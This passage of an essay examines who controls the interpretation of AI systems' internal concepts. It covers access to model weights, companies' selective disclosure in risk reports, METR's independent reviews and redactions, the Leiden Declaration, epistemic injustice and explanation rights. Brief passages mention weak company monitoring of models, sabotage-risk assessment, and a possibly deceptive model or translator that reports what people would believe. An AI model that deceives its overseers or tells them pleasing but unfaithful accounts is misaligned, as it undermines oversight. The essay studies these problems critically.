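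Language models meet some of these conditions fairly well. They learn many connected facts, mostly from human writing, so they should agree with people about much of the world. The success of vec2vec also suggests that translation without paired examples can work between two text models. But the conditions fail for the concepts that are hardest to translate, because the first model assumes that people already have a counterpart for every concept.

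Goldwasser and colleagues measure errors by comparing translations with those of an imaginary mermaid who is fluent in English and the whales' language. If the whales discussed a sensation from their sonar that English has no word for, the mermaid might translate it as "something about echolocation". A translator that gave the same answer would count as correct, but people would learn almost nothing about the sensation. Goldwasser and colleagues also point out that two beings could talk through a mistaken translator and both find the conversation natural. Researchers can at least intervene on a neural network's states, which they can't do with a whale.

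### What a faithful translation requires

Someone who claims to have translated a machine concept faithfully should be able to show that:

- **It has the right scope and consequences.** The translation picks out the same cases as the machine concept, and people can work out from it what the system will do in them.
- **It holds on new cases.** These should include some where people would naturally give the wrong answer and somebody has an independent way to know the right one.
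- **The system uses the concept.** When researchers change the state that represents it, behaviour changes as the translation predicts, including on inputs that played no part in finding that state.
- **The content comes from the system.** The same method should fail on an untrained network, and it shouldn't report facts that only the translator has learned.
- **Rival translations do worse.** If several do equally well, the translator should say what they have in common and where they differ.
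- **Gaps and assumptions are visible.** A concept with no human equivalent needs a new word or an admission that something is missing, and a familiar word that fits only roughly needs a warning.

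## Who controls the interpretation

Most of these tests require enough access to the system to read its activations, change them, and repeat the procedure on an untrained copy. For many of the most capable models, only their developers have that access, so everyone else learns what the models represent mainly from what the developers choose to tell them.

*Interpretive power* is the ability to decide what people take a machine's concepts or results to mean. A company that publishes the only description of its model's concepts has a lot of it even if the description is wrong, while a student with a better description that nobody reads has none. This power can come from controlling a model's weights, the tools for reading them, the models that write explanations, or the decision about what to publish and when.

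### Weights and tools

Anyone can download the Lean code for the Riemann proof. But whatever concept led Claude to suggest a long chain of theta lifts may exist only in Claude's activations, and Anthropic doesn't release the weights that outsiders would need to compute them. Mathematicians looking for the concept would need the company's permission. Chess researchers have the same problem with AlphaZero. DeepMind never released its weights, so outsiders can't repeat Schut and colleagues' search for its concepts, and Lomasov and colleagues studied a different network.

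Google released the weights of its Gemma models, which made it easier for outsiders to test whether models can describe the new words they learn. Africa and Holmes tested this with a newer Gemma model and two other models with public weights. Outsiders can't run this kind of experiment on a model they can reach only through a chat window.

People who have a model's weights still need tools to interpret them, and these tools can be expensive to make. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) is a free collection of sparse autoencoders for the Gemma 2 models. Training them took more than a fifth of the computing power OpenAI used to train GPT-3, an amount few universities could afford. Whoever builds a dictionary of features also makes choices, such as its size, that affect which concepts other people find in it.

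### Models that write the explanations

Rubinstein, who wrote the long guide to the Riemann proof, doesn't work for Anthropic, but he had help writing it from Anthropic's Claude and from models made by OpenAI and Google. He also used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to run his check of the Lean files on his university's computers. Anthropic employees working with Claude produced the much shorter version of the proof. So Anthropic, whose model helped find the proof, also supplied much of what was used to explain it.

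This matters little for the check. Claude Code ran the programs, but independent kernels did the checking, and Rubinstein published the scripts so that anyone could repeat it. No kernel can check an explanation, so readers may never notice if a model leaves out an important idea or explains it with a familiar one that doesn't quite fit. There is reason for caution, because Li and colleagues' verbalizer reported facts it had learned itself as though they came from another model. Nobody has shown that Rubinstein's guide has faults of this kind, and using models from three companies gave him some protection against them.

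The same dependence gave more people access to the proof. Rubinstein posted the first version of his guide one day after the proof's release, which he could not have done without AI. Torres reports that the readers who used AI models took about eight hours to find possible problems in Masullo's draft, which Conrad, a specialist, had been reading for months. Even Alpöge worked with Claude in areas of number theory that he says he had hardly mastered. Before such models existed, people who wanted an expert's help with a difficult argument had to know an expert with time to spare.

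So AI models may shift power over interpretation from specialists to the companies that build the models. Readers with no access to a specialist could easily be better off as a result. But a quick explanation may not give them much understanding. Cohn thinks current models are much better at solving mathematical problems than at explaining the solutions to people. He also argues that nobody learns anything deeply by passively absorbing it, however good the teacher, because learners have to question the ideas and reconstruct them for themselves.

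### What to publish, and when

Alpöge wrote that he finished the Riemann proof late on a Sunday night, then messaged Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and eventually asked whether he could announce it. He said that "there was a constraint to respect", but not what it was or who imposed it. He called the timing "horrible" and took sole responsibility for feeling that he couldn't wait any longer. He anticipated a cynical explanation and denied it, but outsiders can't check this.

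The decision not to release a paper seems to have been his. It left his note, a few pages long, as the only account by anyone who knew how he and Claude had found the proof. But releasing all the code let other people start explaining it without asking him, which gave away much of his control over the interpretation.

The timing also affected people outside the company. According to Torres, Ravi Vakil of Stanford had planned to post Masullo's draft a year later, but posted it in a hurry on the day of Alpöge's release.

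Anthropic's reports on the risks of its own models are a clearer case of a company shaping what people believe. Anthropic publishes one version and shares a fuller internal one with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) used the internal version of the August 2026 report for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They tended to agree with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe was low. But examples missing from the public version led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

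The wording of a result can matter as much as the evidence for it. In the public version of the same report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research a good deal, though by less than a factor of two. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares this with the private version, where Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and said this was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure might plausibly be above two. METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two". Both descriptions are accurate, but they give readers different impressions, and Anthropic chose which one the public read first.

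### The Leiden Declaration

Mathematicians had complained about the companies' influence months before the Riemann proof. About 60 mathematicians, computer scientists, philosophers, historians and social scientists met in Leiden in September 2025, and a working group of 16 spent the next eight months writing a joint text. They published the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (Alper, Barany and colleagues, 2026) on 2 June 2026 with the endorsement of the International Mathematical Union. It had more than 130 signatories on the first day, according to Gizmodo, and the number has since passed 2,600.

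Several of the complaints concern interpretive power:

- Companies announce results in press releases and blog posts, often without a paper, before other mathematicians can evaluate them. The working group thinks this exaggerates what the tools did and plays down the human work behind them.
- Mathematicians may choose questions because machines can answer them, rather than because experts think they matter.
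- Universities are short of money, so mathematicians who work with companies often have to do so on unequal terms.
- Mathematicians have a recognised voice in public policy, but none in the corporate decisions that increasingly affect their subject.

The working group also holds that nobody should need proprietary knowledge or equipment to understand a proof. It wants automated mathematics laboratories that are independent of industry, publicly funded computing, legal help for mathematicians negotiating with companies, and human descriptions of the central arguments that machines produce.

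The Riemann release partly meets these standards. Anyone can check the public code with free software, but the release came without a paper or a full description of the central argument. De Toffoli and Duede report that many mathematicians believe AI companies have ignored the declaration, including its call for open science, and have announced breakthroughs without waiting for the usual review.

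Review before publication would have made mathematicians wait months or years for a proof that other people confirmed within a day. During that time, only the company and its chosen reviewers could have studied it. The declaration doesn't represent every mathematician's view. Christoph Sorger, the union's secretary general, said he didn't expect all his colleagues to agree with every sentence.

### Missing words and injustice

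In *Epistemic Injustice* (2007), the philosopher Miranda Fricker offers a theory of what is wrong when some people have too little say in how others interpret their lives. She describes Carmita Wood, who left her job at Cornell University in the 1970s because a professor kept molesting her. When Wood applied for unemployment benefits, she could not describe why she had left and gave "personal reasons", so officials turned her down. Women who met to discuss such experiences later settled on the term "sexual harassment".

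Fricker calls this *hermeneutical injustice* (hermeneutics is the study of interpretation). It happens when people can't make sense of an important experience, or can't explain it to others, because people like them have had too little part in creating shared concepts. She distinguishes it from bad luck, such as having an illness that no doctor yet understands. The patient also lacks a concept they badly need, but this isn't an injustice if nobody shut them out of the search for one.

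*Epistemic Injustice in Generative AI* (Kay, Kasirzadeh and Mohamed, 2024) extends the theory to AI models that produce text and images. It describes two new kinds of hermeneutical harm. In one, a model's output sounds knowledgeable but misrepresents a group's experiences because the model lacks an understanding of them. In the other, AI gives some people worse access to knowledge than others because of who they are or, for example, which language they speak.

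Machine concepts could cause a third kind of harm, which is closer to Wood's case. Suppose the credit system that Cappelen and Dever imagine labels Lucie "high risk", and the phrase stands for a machine concept nobody has translated. Lucie can't say what is wrong with the decision because she doesn't know what the label means. A new word might help, as "sexual harassment" did, but the women who chose that term already knew the experience it described. Lucie would first need someone to study the system.

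Whether this is injustice or bad luck depends on why the concept is missing. If nobody could translate it, Lucie looks more like the patient with the unexplained illness. But the bank's choice to use a system it didn't understand weakens the comparison, because nobody chooses to have an illness. If the company could translate the concept but doesn't try, or won't let anyone else try, Fricker's description fits well.

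### When institutions no longer need people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a broader danger. It argues that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they depend on people. Companies need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and culture needs people to create it and pass it on. If AI systems can do all of this more cheaply, institutions will have less reason to respond to what people want. People could still vote and complain, but they would have less leverage. This could happen without any AI system seeking power, because each replacement may look sensible to whoever makes it.

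The changes could also reinforce each other. A company that no longer needs many workers can use its profits to influence laws, and a government that gets most of its taxes from such companies has less reason to resist. People who no longer understand how an institution makes decisions would find it harder to notice if it stopped serving them.

This is a forecast. Critics can reply that people might use capable AI systems to monitor institutions and defend their own interests, and that earlier machines replaced much labour without taking away people's political rights. Kulveit and colleagues would answer that earlier machines left people with other work that institutions needed. Much depends on whether institutions continue to require human understanding, as the Clay Mathematics Institute still does for its prize. Journals and universities could keep similar rules, but those that did would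 be slower than rivals that dropped them.

Ted Chiang imagined a later stage in *Catching Crumbs from the Table*, a very short story published in *Nature* in 2000. Enhanced "metahumans" have advanced so far in science that no ordinary human has submitted original research for 25 years. Human scientists instead interpret the metahumans' work by studying possibly incomplete translations of their papers, taking apart their devices to find out how they work, and observing their laboratories from a distance. The narrator defends this as real scholarship and hopes that humans will notice applications that the metahumans have missed.

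Rubinstein's guide and Sernau's readable edition look like early examples of such interpretive work. But Chiang's scientists still interpreted results themselves, whereas Claude helped write both of these texts. People could lose influence over how results are interpreted, as well as over which results are found.

### Opening the weights

If companies released their weights, anyone with enough computing power could test a company's interpretation and offer a better one. This would be particularly useful because several interpretations can fit the same network perfectly well, as Méloux and colleagues found, and a company that finds one has no obvious reason to look for the others.

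The main argument against releasing weights is that people can retrain an open model to remove its safeguards, and the company can't take the weights back once people have copied them. People also can't learn from the weights alone where a model's concepts came from. When Claude answered English questions in Russian, descriptions of its activations suggested a cause, but researchers could trace it further only because they had the training data. Outsiders with only the weights would have had to guess at the cause.

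A company could instead let researchers run experiments on its computers without releasing the weights. This reduces the risk of misuse, but the company can still decide who gets access and which experiments they may run.

### Independent evaluators

Anthropic has gone some way towards this with METR. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) announced in October that a METR team would have access similar to an employee's. 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*, an article for a Japanese news site, reports that the team's six members can use nearly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors, and that Anthropic cannot veto the publication of their analyses. Jurkovic and colleagues had worked under older terms, which allowed Anthropic to veto or redact their review, though it made no redactions.

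Evaluators with this kind of access can contradict the company in public. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low but thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold.

But Anthropic can still remove evidence. For *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR's evaluators worked at the company for over eleven weeks and concluded that it was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before. Anthropic let them publish this conclusion but redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and METR and Anthropic's researchers were both unsure how to combine it, but readers had no means of reaching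 an interpretation other than METR's.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) lists other limits on METR's independence. Midway through the work, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable. One member of the team had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague reviewed that person's work. METR took no payment, but acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions.

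Anthropic has serious reasons for withholding some information. It says that some details would help malicious users and others, such as how much computing power it uses, are commercially sensitive. It also said the redactions in the November assessment were meant to avoid speeding up other AI developers, a goal that people worried about the pace of AI should share. METR has sometimes agreed with such decisions. METR (2026) examined five redactions in an earlier report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 and thought that disclosing the material would have put Anthropic at some disadvantage without helping the public much.

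These reasons justify keeping training methods secret, but they don't justify describing 1.97 as less than two, since "roughly two" would have revealed no more about how Anthropic trains its models. METR published a table of the kinds of evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers at least know where the gaps are.

### A right to an explanation

Access for evaluators doesn't help Lucie, who wants to know why she didn't get a loan. Article 86 of the European Union's AI Act gives people a right to an explanation when a high-risk AI system is used to make a decision about them. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must believe that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation that used the system must clearly explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right covers high-risk uses such as credit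 scoring and recruitment, but not systems that help to run critical infrastructure.

It is unclear whether this right applies yet. In 2026 the EU amended the Act and postponed the main duties for these high-risk systems by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, according to *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026). Article 86 is in a different chapter from those duties, in a section on remedies, and was originally due to apply from August 2026, so Lucie might argue that she already has the right. But the right depends on the high-risk category, and the duties to document such systems and keep records, which would make a good explanation possible, start later. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, says the Act won't take full effect until 2028.

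People in the EU already have a related right under its data protection law when a decision is fully automated. A phone company had refused an Austrian woman a contract costing about ten euros a month because of an automated credit check. In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice held that she was entitled to know, in terms she could understand, which of her data the check had used and how, and that sending her a complicated formula would not be enough. It suggested that telling her how different data would have changed the result might be sufficient. A company that claims an explanation would reveal trade secrets must show them to a court or regulator, which weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the person's right to an explanation.

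An explanation of this kind answers some "what if" questions without translating any machine concept. If Lucie learns that she would have got the loan with an income 2,000 euros higher, she can act on that, although she still doesn't know what "high risk" stands for. The bank may not know either if it bought the system from another company. Such a right doesn't guarantee that the explanation is faithful unless someone independent can test it against the system.

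Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the Act places excessive demands on high-risk systems, and that the 2026 changes mostly gave the EU more time. A strict right to an explanation could also push banks towards simpler systems, which are easier to explain but make more mistakes. It would not help mathematicians, since a theorem isn't a decision about anyone.

### Competing translators

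Several models from different companies could each translate the same concept or explain the same proof, so that no company's version is the only one. Proof checking already works like this. Six kernels accepted the compact Riemann proof, and a mistake in one would probably have made its result differ from the others.

Kernels can check each other because they all apply the same fixed rules. Nobody has such rules for explanations, and models trained on similar human writing may make the same mistakes. Translators could also all learn to report what people would believe, like the human simulator in the diamond example. Agreement between translators is therefore fairly weak evidence. Disagreement is more useful because it shows people where to look, but people still need access to the original system to find out which translator is right.

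### Machines that teach

Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025) propose that AI systems should help people understand them. In *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, they describe a conversation in which a language model works out what the user knows and misunderstands, and adapts its explanations, while the user comes to understand the model better. The model takes an active part in this *agentic interpretability*, unlike in methods that only inspect a network's internal states.

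The proposal addresses a weakness of the AlphaZero experiment, in which the grandmasters saw the same calculations regardless of what they had misunderstood. A model that detected a player's mistake could choose the next puzzle to correct it, which is the kind of help Vygotsky had in mind. It could also prompt students to work things out for themselves, as Cohn thinks they must. It could help beginners as readily as grandmasters, so agentic interpretability is probably the best hope for people who want expert knowledge but have no expert to ask.

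When a model teaches people its concepts, the model and its developer have considerable power over how people interpret them. A teacher decides what to explain and when the student has understood enough, and students can't easily notice what the teacher leaves out. Kim, Hewitt and colleagues accept that their approach gives up completeness for interaction, which makes it less suitable for high-stakes safety work, where a model might be deceptive. They also warn that the results would be hard to evaluate, because the student is part of the process and each conversation is different.

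Researchers could avoid some of these problems by testing students after the lessons without the model's help. Each student would predict what the system does in new cases, including some where its answer would surprise most people. A student who learned only a pleasant story would do badly on the surprising cases. But the testers would need to choose the cases and run the system themselves, which requires access that companies now control.
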